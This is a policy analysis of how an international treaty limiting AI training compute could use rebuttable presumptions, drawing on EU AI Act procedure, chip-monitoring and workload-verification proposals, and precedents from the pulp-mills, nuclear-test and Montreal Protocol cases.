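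Article 52 does not list the evidence that would make an argument "sufficiently substantiated". The Commission has issued guidelines on the rules for AI models, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that these carry weight because the Commission is the only enforcer. The Commission also judges rebuttals, so it would enforce the duties on a provider whose rebuttal it had rejected. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting a provider's arguments, so later applicants may have little to learn from earlier ones.

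Companies can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, and a state that signs a compute treaty would want comparable protection. It might also be less willing than a company to accept a decision from an enforcer that acts alone. The EU example shows that lawmakers can put into force a compute presumption with a rebuttal procedure, but it is weaker evidence that rival governments would accept one.

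The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms, more efficient hardware and the state of the art. Without such changes, models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would fall further behind the most capable models each year, and the presumption about their capabilities would be wrong more often. Treaty drafters face the same problem on a larger scale. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their first compute threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

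### A model clause

A treaty might forbid states to train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP but let them train specialised models of any size, with an annex defining both kinds. Under the following clause, a state's declared training compute would trigger a presumption that it can rebut.

A treaty could require each party to declare any training run that it expects to bring a model's total training compute above 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The party would declare the run 30 days before it starts, state the expected total and the kind of model, and correct any error within 14 days of discovering it. If a declaration or correction shows that a model has taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including the training of any earlier model from which the party developed it, the tribunal would presume that the model is general-purpose. The party could rebut this presumption by showing that the model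 is more likely than not specialised, but the presumption would stand if the tribunal remained undecided. The party would have to submit its evidence within 60 days of a complaint, and could reopen the case if tests of the finished model provided important new evidence. The presumption would not apply if the treaty body had approved the run in advance and the party had kept to the approved plan, and it would not establish that the party intended to break the treaty. Failure to make a required declaration would be a separate breach. If a complainant proved that an undeclared run had brought a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, the tribunal would apply the same presumption, and the party could rebut it only by clear and convincing evidence.

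Paragraph 1 asks for declarations at half the limit so that a modest error doesn't decide whether the treaty body hears about a run at all. For an ordinary language model, developers can estimate the total from the design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using about 37 billion parameters for each token. A standard estimate of training compute, six times the parameters times the tokens, comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give. Inspectors could compare such a figure with an estimate based on the number of chips and how long they ran. A large difference would be a reason to ask what else the chips were doing, though it would not prove a violation.

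The trigger in paragraph 2 depends on a precise rule for counting operations. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most AI training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise. Read literally, that definition might exclude most training operations. The MIRI draft counts operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. The annex to the model clause could adopt the same rule.

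Counting earlier training toward a compute threshold prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. The EU Act counts cumulative computation, but the MIRI draft's numerical limits apply to each run. Under the MIRI draft, twelve further training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each would add more than 10²⁴ FLOP to an old model without any single run passing the 10²³ limit, though each would still need the inspectors' permission.

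The clause presumes that the model is general-purpose. Under a treaty with this particular ban, that finding completes the breach, because the declaration has already established the model's size. The clause does not require a state to prove that its model is safe, which current tests cannot do. It does depend heavily on the annex's definitions, since a protein model that can also follow written instructions might fall on either side of a vague one.

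Under paragraph 3 the state bears the burden of persuasion, but only to the ordinary civil standard, so evidence slightly in its favour would be enough to clear the protein-design run. Paragraph 4 avoids the timing problem in the EU procedure by letting the state return with tests of the finished model.

The approval in paragraph 5 lets cautious states settle the matter before they spend money on a run. It is voluntary, so an inspector who never replies cannot stop the training, but a state that goes ahead without approval risks having to defend itself later. Paragraph 6 responds to Article II of the MIRI draft. If a state misclassified a model, the tribunal should not also declare that the state is seeking superintelligence, particularly where that finding could help justify force.

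### Whether the trigger punishes honesty

Paragraph 7 deals with the most serious objection to the presumption, which is that governments have a reason to declare less if it applies only to declared runs. A state that declares a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP gives its rivals the fact they need to accuse it, which they would not have if it had hidden the run. When governments declare less, the treaty body loses information that its other checks depend on.

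The usual reply is that failing to declare must cost more than declaring. A rough calculation shows how much more. Let L be the loss to a state from a finding of breach, and r the chance that a state with a permitted run declares it and then fails to rebut the presumption. Let s be the cost of revealing confidential information. Let q be the chance that others discover an undeclared run, and F the additional penalty for hiding it. If discovery always leads to a finding of breach, declaring is cheaper when

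r × L + s < q × (L + F)

If L is 100 units, r is 0.2 and s is 10, declaring has an expected loss of 30. If the chance of discovery, q, is 0.1, hiding the run has a lower expected loss unless F is more than 200, twice the loss from the breach. If q is 0.4, hiding has an expected loss of 40 even without an additional penalty, so none is necessary. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the reply depends on detection. Much of the monitoring equipment is not ready, so q might be low for some years, and the penalties would have to be correspondingly severe.

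It may be easier to reduce the expected loss from declaring. If better confidentiality reduced s to 2 and a clearer definition of specialised models reduced r to 0.05, that loss would be 7. The expected loss from hiding the run would be 10, even with a discovery rate of 0.1 and no additional penalty. The right to rebut the presumption also keeps the loss from declaring down. If the presumption were conclusive, r would be 1 and the loss from declaring would be 110. At the same discovery rate, the additional penalty would then have to exceed 1,000 to make declaring worthwhile.

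By this test, the later MIRI draft gives states weak reasons to be honest. It shares declarations with two rival powers, which raises s for almost every state. The online draft's confidentiality rule was better. The later draft also requires a state that discovers a run above the limits to report and halt it. But when a government reports a company's unauthorised run, as the treaty requires, the wording of Article II still treats that run as aimed at creating superintelligence. Either draft could sensibly add leniency for states that report a violation before anyone else raises it.

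Under the model clause, a state that declares a training run has to meet only the ordinary standard of proof to rebut the presumption. A state that hides a run must produce clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard used in some American civil cases, and also faces a second finding of breach for failing to declare. This gives states more reason to be honest without increasing the penalty for every violation. The clause could be harsh on a government that didn't know about a run in a university laboratory, so the consequences of the second breach ought to depend on whether the government knew or should have known.

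The EU Act avoids much of the problem because notification leads to duties rather than guilt. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider did not notify it, but designation by itself only imposes the duties that notification would have, so the Act has to rely on fines to deter providers from staying silent. A treaty could similarly make a declared run above the limit trigger an inspection, and presume a breach only if the state refuses the inspection or fails to explain the run. States would then have even less reason to avoid declaring runs, but the response to a forbidden run would be slower.

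These incentives would do little to change the behaviour of a state that is deliberately training a forbidden model. Such a state expects its rebuttal to fail, so declaring the training would bring it little benefit and an early complaint. To catch it, the treaty body would need a trigger that does not depend on the state's own reports.

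## Presumptions triggered by undeclared use of monitored chips

Chip monitoring can give a treaty body evidence that the accused state never volunteered. Inspectors might find a cluster missing from the chip register, a registered cluster doing undeclared work, or a period in which the monitoring equipment recorded nothing. Any of these could point to a secret training run, but some are much better evidence than others, so attaching the same presumption to all of them would often lead to wrong conclusions.

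### Clusters missing from the register

The MIRI draft requires states to register every "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips, in one place or networked together, with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Under Article V, a state has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to move its clusters into declared facilities and submit the register. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state must update it at least every 90 days and obtain approval before moving any chips.

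Suppose inspectors find 24 unregistered H100s in a university basement. The state has broken Article V, and nobody needs a presumption to prove it. What the chips have been doing is a separate question. The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second, so at 40 per cent of peak one chip performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day:

989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

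The 24 chips would need more than three years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit for training a new model. If the treaty were a year old, it would be absurd to presume that they had reached it. But they could have passed the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model, in about four months. Ten thousand H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in three days.

A presumption about unregistered clusters should depend on how much computation the chips could have done. The treaty body would multiply the number of chips by the number of days since they were last accounted for, and presume a prohibited run only if the total was large enough for one.

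Absence from the register is weaker evidence in a treaty's first months, because governments don't know where all their chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect facilities with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. A government could honestly overlook a cluster of a few hundred chips, but would struggle to claim it didn't know about one with 50,000. The excuse should also weaken over time. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, as the MIRI draft proposes, gaps in old records could explain only unregistered chips made before the treaty.

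Article V counts broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. In effect, this is a presumption that only the certificate can rebut, so an engineer's testimony that a chip is dead makes no difference. The rule makes sense for an inventory, since otherwise chips could be removed from the register on their owner's word. It would make less sense as evidence of use. Counting 2,000 dead chips in a storeroom as working would create enough unaccounted compute for a prohibited run in about 15 days, even though inspectors could see that none of them was plugged in. A treaty could keep such chips on the register but leave them out of the calculation of unexplained use once inspectors had sealed the storeroom.

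### Undeclared work on registered chips

When a registered cluster runs undeclared work, the treaty body knows where the chips are and may know roughly how hard they worked, but not whether the work was forbidden. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to detect undeclared work. Devices record a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. If everything matches, the verifier can be satisfied that the cluster ran nothing else. The method does not determine which workloads a treaty should allow.

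Undeclared work can be legal under the MIRI draft. Article IV lets developers carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone, and Article VII lists workload declarations only as one of the methods that the technical body may use. A weather forecast that somebody forgot to log would at worst be a reporting failure. The exception for small training runs covers little on a large cluster, though, because 5,000 H100s pass 10²² FLOP in less than an hour and a half.

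Large registered clusters are a sensible place to look for violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that even somebody with a small secret data centre would want to use monitored clusters for large-scale training, which takes more compute than a small site can supply. But these clusters also run most of the world's permitted AI work, and presumably account for most of the clerical errors. An unexplained job on one of them is a good reason to require an explanation from the state, since it has the logs. If the state offers none, a presumption of breach is easier to justify when the job was large and the chips exchanged data as they would in training.

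### How large a gap should count

Suppose a registered facility has 100,000 H100s, and declared workloads explain 95 per cent of its chip time. The remaining 5 per cent is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which perform about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day. They could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, or about three if they used 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on an H100.

The importance of a 5 per cent gap depends on the size of the facility:

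| H100s in the facility | Chips equivalent to a 5 per cent gap | Time those chips need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Gap that would reach 10²⁴ FLOP over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 585 days | 8 per cent |
| 10,000 | 500 | 59 days | 0.8 per cent |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 6 days | 0.08 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 14 hours | 0.008 per cent |

The limit on training compute is the same for facilities of every size, so a trigger set as a percentage would be too strict for small facilities and too lax for large ones. With a 5 per cent trigger, the owner of 1,000 chips would face the presumption over a gap that would need a year and a half to supply enough compute for a prohibited run. The owner of a million chips could leave 4 per cent unexplained without facing it, even though that gap could supply that much compute in about 18 hours. Operators would probably still prefer a percentage, because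 faults and clerical errors grow with the number of chips.

An absolute quantity fits the danger better. At 40 per cent of peak, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100-days (one H100-day is one chip running for a day), and a treaty could set the trigger at that figure or some fraction of it. But to stay below the trigger, the operator of 100,000 chips would have to explain more than 99.9 per cent of a year's chip time. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with material unaccounted for in large plants, where small measurement errors add up. If ordinary faults set off the presumption at every big data centre every year, it would be useless for identifying a state that cheated.

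A third possibility is to wait for a repeated pattern, since a cooling failure might explain one gap but not six similar ones in different months. But a large facility needs only one gap to do prohibited work, so a treaty body that waited for a pattern could be too late. Repeated gaps can also have an innocent cause, such as a faulty sensor that produces the same gap every week. Repetition is therefore more useful for strengthening a suspicion than for deciding whether to ask questions.

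The best trigger probably combines these measures. The state would have to explain any gap above a fixed number of H100-days. If its explanation failed, the tribunal would presume a breach only if the gap was also well above the normal error rate for that kind of facility, or if similar gaps recurred. The trigger should also account for how concentrated the gap is, because a single training run is a more likely explanation when 5,000 neighbouring chips have no records for the same six days than when every chip in the building is missing about an hour of records each day.

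### When a check fails

Of the possible chip triggers, missing or broken monitoring is the weakest evidence of a breach, and it may also be the most common. When a power meter is dead, nobody can tell from it whether the chips were used at all, let alone for something forbidden.

Some failures are more informative than a meter that has stopped working. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. Devices on a data centre's network cables turn the traffic into short codes called hashes, which anyone with the original data can recompute but which don't reveal the data themselves. The verifier receives the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.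 Machines that each side trusts then re-run the work and compare results.

If the operator cannot produce data that matches the hash, Cankaya treats the check as failed. The operator is responsible for keeping the data, so a treaty could fairly require an explanation and presume a breach if none came. If the data matches but re-running the work gives a different result, the operator may have described the work falsely, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. That seems enough to shift the burden of production, but not the burden of persuasion. When the two sides' machines produce conflicting outputs, the system releases no result and the parties investigate. The verifier's own machine may be at fault, so there is no good reason to shift any burden to the state.

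A mismatch alone cannot show whether someone cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya warns that cheating becomes less risky if operators can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but that false alarms will quickly destroy the agreement if verifiers treat every bug as a violation.

The statistics of random checks make false alarms hard to avoid. If a fraction p of workloads would fail a check and the verifier samples n of them, then

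chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cankaya uses this formula to show that verifiers need surprisingly few checks. With 3,000 samples, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding a flaw that affects one workload in a thousand. But if innocent faults spoil one check in a thousand, the same calculation gives an honest state a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of 3,000 checks. A presumption triggered by a single failed check would therefore apply to almost every state, including honest ones.

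The parties therefore need a fault budget, an agreed rate of failures that they will treat as normal. Cankaya proposes one for the narrower purpose of protecting the inspected state against spying, because a verifier's machine could deliberately cause faults and leak a little secret information with each one. A fault rate above the budget would make the two sides suspicious. A treaty with presumptions would need another budget so that the state is not blamed for ordinary breakdowns.

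In the example, an honest state would expect three failures in 3,000 checks. If faults occurred independently, it would have ten or more failures in only about one of every 900 rounds of checks, so a budget of nine would nearly always spare it. But real faults tend to come in batches. One bad cable, for example, can corrupt hundreds of records, so the parties would have to measure faults in trials before setting the budget. Cankaya also wants testing beforehand to identify common false alarms and their causes.

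Staying within the budget would not prove innocence. In the 100,000-chip facility, a prohibited run might use only 0.08 per cent of the year's chip time. If the samples represented chip time evenly, the run would add two or three failures to the three expected from an honest operator. The parties can use the budget to decide when to investigate, but it is too imprecise to establish whether a breach occurred.

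Once failures exceed the budget, Cankaya wants the parties to follow an agreed procedure that requires increasing disclosure and ends by attributing the problem to technical error or malice. The design doesn't specify what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question. The MIRI draft offers some possible steps. If a state's clarification doesn't settle a concern, the Executive Council can approve a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. A treaty could add an earlier stage in which the operator releases more records to the isolated computers, so that a faulty cable doesn't immediately lead to an inspection by foreign officials.

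The investigation might still end without an answer, because the records needed to settle the matter may never have existed. A presumption would then decide the case. Deciding against the state because of a sensor failure alone would be harsh, particularly if the sensor belonged to the verifier. An operator's failure to report a fault, or refusal to allow repairs, would be a better trigger because the operator chose to act that way.

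### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

Article VII(3) of the MIRI draft also deals with doubt, but without addressing guilt. If the technical body judges that current methods cannot give enough assurance that hardware is not doing prohibited work, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that it stays off.

Under this rule, a state can lose the use of its hardware without any finding or suspicion of wrongdoing, simply because the technical body lacks a method that works on that kind of chip. The loss lasts until the doubt is resolved. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a facility with 100,000 of them contains roughly $3 billion worth of chips, which typically have a useful life of only a few years. Like the inspectors' right to withhold approval for a training run, the rule makes the state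 bear the losses while doubt remains.

The rule's main advantage is that violations are easy to prove. A state breaks it by leaving the chips on, and a power meter can show whether they are running now, even though it may be impossible to establish what they computed last month. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching hardware off as the fallback when verification fails. They consider a complete shutdown reliable even in the worst case, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

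If nobody can explain what 5,000 chips did last week, switching them off today prevents another run but doesn't show whether last week's run produced a prohibited model. The tribunal still needs evidence or a presumption to decide that. The power-off rule does, however, prevent a run from continuing while the state prepares its answer. The draft gives the state five days to clarify, and those chips need six days to reach the limit, so without an order to switch them off, a run could be almost finished when the answer arrived.

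The burden would probably be heaviest at the beginning, when verification is least developed. Scher and colleagues expect that operators would have to either accept continuous on-site monitoring or shut down until better technology was ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, similarly concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. A government that had broken no rule could therefore lose much of its AI computing because verification technology was not ready.

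Article VII(3) offers such a government little protection. It sets no time limit, provides no compensation, and doesn't specify whether an order should cover one rack or the whole building. As with findings of breach, only the United States and China could block an order against themselves. An order limited to the affected chips, with a review date and a right of appeal, would be easier to accept.

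A treaty with a fair version of this rule could adopt a more cautious presumption, because once the suspect chips are off, the tribunal has less reason to rush its decision on whether the state broke the treaty.

### Reports of compute use by category

Fewer of these disputes would arise if operators could explain more of their chip time from the start. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for research, serving customers and other categories. Outside auditors would check that the compute they can see matches the reported split, and that the company isn't using any hidden compute.

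Under the reporting system that Dean and Larsen (2026) describe in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a company would log every workload with its chip-hours, chip type, time and user, convert the total into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and sort the work into categories. It would publish the result about every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. In their example, 64 per cent of compute goes to research that makes models more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers. Another 7 per cent is idle because the chips are spares, out of service or newly arrived.

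Measuring the idle share could be especially useful to a compute treaty. In a facility with 100,000 H100s, a 7 per cent idle share is 7,000 chips. If nobody can confirm that they were idle, they count as unaccounted compute and could have reached the limit in a little over four days. Power readings might confirm that all of them were idle without revealing anything about the company's research.

The reports would still be too imprecise to rule out a prohibited run. Dean and Larsen estimate that if companies were under strong pressure to cheat, the error would be about 6 per cent even with additional auditing measures. That is larger than the 5 per cent gap in the earlier example. Their proposal is meant to slow AI development by cutting the share of compute that goes to research on more capable models, for instance from about two-thirds to a fifth, and a 6 per cent error would not hide a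 change that large. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on a single run would require far more precise reports. Cankaya argues more generally that broad totals, such as the split between training and inference, give too little protection against covert development, and wants evidence about individual workloads instead. In a blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

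Companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measurements of the company's work, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. The company's filing for its stock market listing breaks down its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the money went to research and development and an estimated third or less to serving customers. Dean and Larsen want compute reports included in financial disclosures because companies can face liability for errors there. However, a treaty body would need the figures in chip time rather than dollars, because the price of an hour varies with the chip and the contract.

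A state that passed such reports to a treaty body would give its rivals evidence against itself, as a state does when it declares a large training run. A gap that the state itself reports should therefore lead to questions and perhaps an inspection. It would be better to presume a breach only when inspectors find a gap that the state left out of its report.

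## Reversed burdens in environmental and fisheries law

Disputes over pollution and fishing resemble a dispute over a training run. The state with the factory or the fleet has the records, its neighbour has suspicions, and the damage may be beyond repair before anyone can prove it. Despite these difficulties, international courts have refused to reverse the burden of proof on the basis of general principles. Governments, however, have several times written something close to a reversal into their own rules, and in two cases monitoring data triggered it.

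### The precautionary principle in court

The argument for reversing the burden of proof rests on the precautionary principle. Its best-known form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Twenty years later, *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, a law journal article, argued that there were good reasons to apply the principle in settling disputes, but that nobody could convincingly claim it was fully applied.

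The Rio wording concerns when a government should act, not who bears the burden of proof in a lawsuit. A government that bans a pesticide on incomplete evidence follows the principle regardless of who would have to prove what if the manufacturer sued. A stronger version of the principle would require anyone who wants to do something risky to show first that it is safe.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina asked the International Court of Justice to reverse the burden of proof. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river that forms the border between the two countries, and a 1975 treaty obliged both states to prevent pollution of the river. Argentina argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to establish that one of the mills, the Orion mill, would not cause significant damage. Uruguay replied that precaution could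 not reverse the burden without an explicit treaty provision.

The Court agreed with Uruguay. It said that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the river treaty, but "it does not follow that it operates as a reversal" of the burden of proof. Argentina still had to prove its allegations, although the Court expected Uruguay to cooperate by supplying evidence in its possession.

The allocation of the burden of proof probably affected the result. Argentina blamed the mill for an algal bloom in February 2009, but the judges were not satisfied that the mill's discharges had caused it. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quotes the central finding that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence. If Uruguay had carried the burden, it would have had to prove that it had been diligent, and the same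 incomplete record might have led to the opposite finding. Uruguay did lose on procedure, because it had authorised the mills without first informing the joint river commission.

Some judges were unhappy with how the majority had handled the science. Al-Khasawneh, who had dissented in *Bosnia Genocide*, wrote a joint dissent with Judge Bruno Simma arguing that the Court should have appointed its own experts, as it had done in *Corfu Channel*. *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* favours more discussion of legal principles and less of chemical substances. Appointing experts is an alternative to shifting the burden because fewer cases then end in doubt. Experts would help less with a training run if the state had already deleted the logs.

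New Zealand had made Argentina's argument fifteen years earlier. In 1974 the ICJ had declined to decide its case against French nuclear tests in the South Pacific because France had promised to stop testing in the atmosphere, but said New Zealand could return to the Court if the basis of that judgment changed. When France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand returned and argued that the precautionary principle obliged France to provide evidence, before testing, that no radioactive material would enter the sea.

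The Court dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3 without deciding the point. As the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation* summarises, the 1974 judgment had rested on a promise about atmospheric tests, so only new atmospheric tests could have reopened it.

Judge Christopher Weeramantry best stated the case for reversing the burden in his dissent from the order (International Court of Justice, 1995). He observed that a state complaining of irreversible damage may be unable to prove it because the other side has most of the information. He thought environmental law needed the precautionary principle to overcome this difficulty.

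Weeramantry still required more than an accusation. He asked whether New Zealand had made out a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer, and examined the structure of the atolls and the effects of earlier explosions. Palmer (1995), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Geoffrey Palmer*, also applied a *prima facie* standard. The dissenters' version of precaution is therefore closer to a presumption with a trigger than to a rule that every accused state must prove its innocence. A compute treaty would fix the trigger beforehand, whereas the judges had to decide for themselves how much evidence was enough.

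The recent climate opinions did not depart from *Pulp Mills* by moving the burden of proof to the accused state. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must take all necessary measures against marine pollution from greenhouse gases, and that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The ICJ advised in July 2025 that states have a demanding duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, but it still required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between a wrongful act and the damage, to be established case by case. Both courts were answering general questions, not resolving disputed facts between two parties, so they had little occasion to decide who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

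### Prohibitions that give way to evidence

Uruguay objected in *Pulp Mills* that the river treaty had no explicit provision reversing the burden of proof. Governments have adopted such provisions for some activities, usually by banning the activity and listing the conditions that must be met before anyone may carry it out.

The London Protocol of 1996, on dumping waste at sea, is the clearest example of a reversed burden. Its predecessor, the London Convention of 1972, banned the dumping of listed dangerous substances and allowed the rest with a permit. Article 4 of the UK Government's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (2016), the official British text, instead bans the dumping of all wastes "with the exception of those listed in Annex 1". The listed wastes, which still need a permit, include dredged material, fish waste, old vessels and platforms, and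 inert geological material, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution*.

Before granting a permit, the national authority must assess the waste, the alternatives to dumping it and the likely effects at the chosen site. Annex 2 prohibits dumping waste that is too poorly described to assess properly. A port that cannot establish what is in its harbour mud must therefore keep the mud on land, and the authority does not have to show that the mud is toxic.

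This means that dumping is prohibited when there is doubt, as a training run is under the MIRI draft when inspectors withhold approval. However, the port makes its case for a permit to its own government. If one state accused another of illegal dumping before an international court, the permit system would not by itself create a presumption of guilt. A list of what is permitted is also easier to draw up for waste than it would be for AI. A laboratory can sample mud, and the kinds of mud do not change much, whereas developers might invent a new kind of model every few months and have to wait for the parties to add each one to the annex.

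Two resolutions of the UN General Assembly dealt with doubt about driftnets in a similar way. These nets, some of them tens of kilometres long, caught dolphins, turtles and seabirds along with the squid or tuna. In resolution 44/225, from December 1989, the Assembly recommended a moratorium on large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by mid-1992. The moratorium would not apply in a region, or could be lifted there, if effective conservation measures were taken based on a "statistically sound analysis" that the interested states had made jointly.

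The requirement of joint analysis was hard to meet, since a fishing state could not satisfy it with its own figures if its critics refused to agree. Two years later, in resolution 46/215, the Assembly called for a complete global moratorium by the end of 1992, on the ground that the evidence had not shown that the harm could be fully prevented. This was a political judgment about a whole industry, not a finding about what any particular vessel had done, and the resolutions were not legally binding.

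### Iran's carbon tetrachloride

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, comes much closer to a presumption triggered by compute data. Each party reports every year how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported. The treaty sets a falling limit on consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The unit is the ODP-tonne, a tonne weighted by how much ozone the chemical destroys. This lets the parties add different chemicals together, much as H100-equivalents combine different chips.

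Iran's 2005 limit for consuming carbon tetrachloride, a solvent, was 11.55 ODP-tonnes, or 15 per cent of its baseline of 77. Iran reported consuming 13.64, about 18 per cent over the limit. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/27* (2006), the parties noted both figures and concluded that "in the absence of further clarification" Iran "is therefore presumed to be in non-compliance with the control measures".

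Iran's own annual report triggered the process, so nobody had to inspect a factory or prove the size of the excess. The parties gave Iran until 31 March 2007 to submit an explanation and a plan for returning to compliance. In the meantime, as long as Iran was working towards the limits, they would treat it as a party in good standing and it would keep receiving international assistance. If it failed to return to compliance in good time, they would consider further measures, such as having other countries stop supplying it with carbon tetrachloride.

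Iran said that laboratories had used the excess for chemical analysis. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/17*, the parties acknowledged that developing countries had no alternative to carbon tetrachloride for some laboratory processes. An earlier decision had told the treaty's Implementation Committee, which examines such cases, to put off considering any developing country that sent evidence of laboratory use with its annual data.

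The case ended in 2007 with the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/27*. The parties accepted that the excess was for laboratory and analytical uses and congratulated Iran on data showing that it had met its limit in 2006. Iran committed to consuming no more than 11.6 ODP-tonnes in 2007 and none in 2008, apart from essential uses the parties might authorise. The parties also repeated their warning about supplies.

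It is unclear whether Iran rebutted the presumption. The title of the decision changed from "potential non-compliance" to "compliance", which suggests that Iran did. But the plan was still meant to ensure Iran's "prompt return to compliance", which suggests that the excess was a breach with a good excuse. The ambiguity did little harm because the main consequence was a plan that Iran had already submitted, but it would matter much more in a compute treaty that allowed sanctions against a state in breach.

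The parties do not always presume non-compliance. When Ecuador reported consuming 122.4 ODP-tonnes of methyl bromide in 2007 against a limit of 53, they decided that it "is therefore in non-compliance", according to the decision on the Ozone Secretariat's website. Ecuador had already submitted a plan of action, while Iran had not yet explained itself. The word "presumed" seems to mark a provisional finding that holds until the party has answered. The Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance by individual parties* lists nine decisions headed "potential non-compliance", from one on Morocco in 2003 to one on Libya in 2011. The Solomon Islands, like Iran, later received a decision headed "compliance", and Somalia received one headed "non-compliance".

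### Small excesses and missing explanations

The procedure has sometimes dealt with tiny quantities. The Ozone Secretariat's *List of implementation committee recommendations* has a 2006 entry for Mauritius, which had consumed 0.033 ODP-tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, or roughly 30 kilograms. Its limit was 15 per cent of a baseline of 0.002 ODP-tonnes, so it had consumed about a hundred times what it was allowed. The Committee noted that Mauritius had stopped consuming the chemical and deferred the case until 2007 under the laboratory-use decision. The trigger caught a harmless amount because it was set as a percentage of a small quantity, and a percentage trigger for unexplained chip time would do the same at a small data centre.

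North Korea's case began when it slightly exceeded its commitments for 2021. It had promised to produce no more than 24.80 ODP-tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants, and to consume no more than 58.00, but it reported 24.81 and 58.03. In 2025 the Committee noted "with serious concern" that it had still received no explanation. By then North Korea had reported larger problems, including breaches of the treaty's own limits for 2024. The Committee asked for explanations and a revised plan by 15 September, and warned that it would otherwise recommend that the parties consider cutting off supplies.

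A state could therefore leave a reported excess unexplained for years and receive mainly letters. This is a weak response to silence, but it may also be why governments report so fully. According to a 2026 committee document from the Ozone Secretariat, 197 parties had reported their data for 2024. In 2025 Israel reported, unprompted, that it had consumed 4.33 ODP-tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons against a limit of 1.6, and the Committee asked it for a plan. Developing countries also have a financial reason to cooperate. By 2007 the treaty's fund had approved over $65 million to help Iran comply. In the earlier comparison between declaring and hiding a training run, L, the loss from a finding of breach, would be very small for such a country.

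Self-reported data cannot reveal production that a party leaves out of its reports. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used in making foam, had been rising for several years although reported production was close to zero. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. A presumption triggered by excess reported consumption could not have caught this, because no excess was reported. The scientists could detect the emissions because CFC-11 escapes into the air, where any country can sample it, but a training run releases nothing comparable.

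### Stockpiled chemicals

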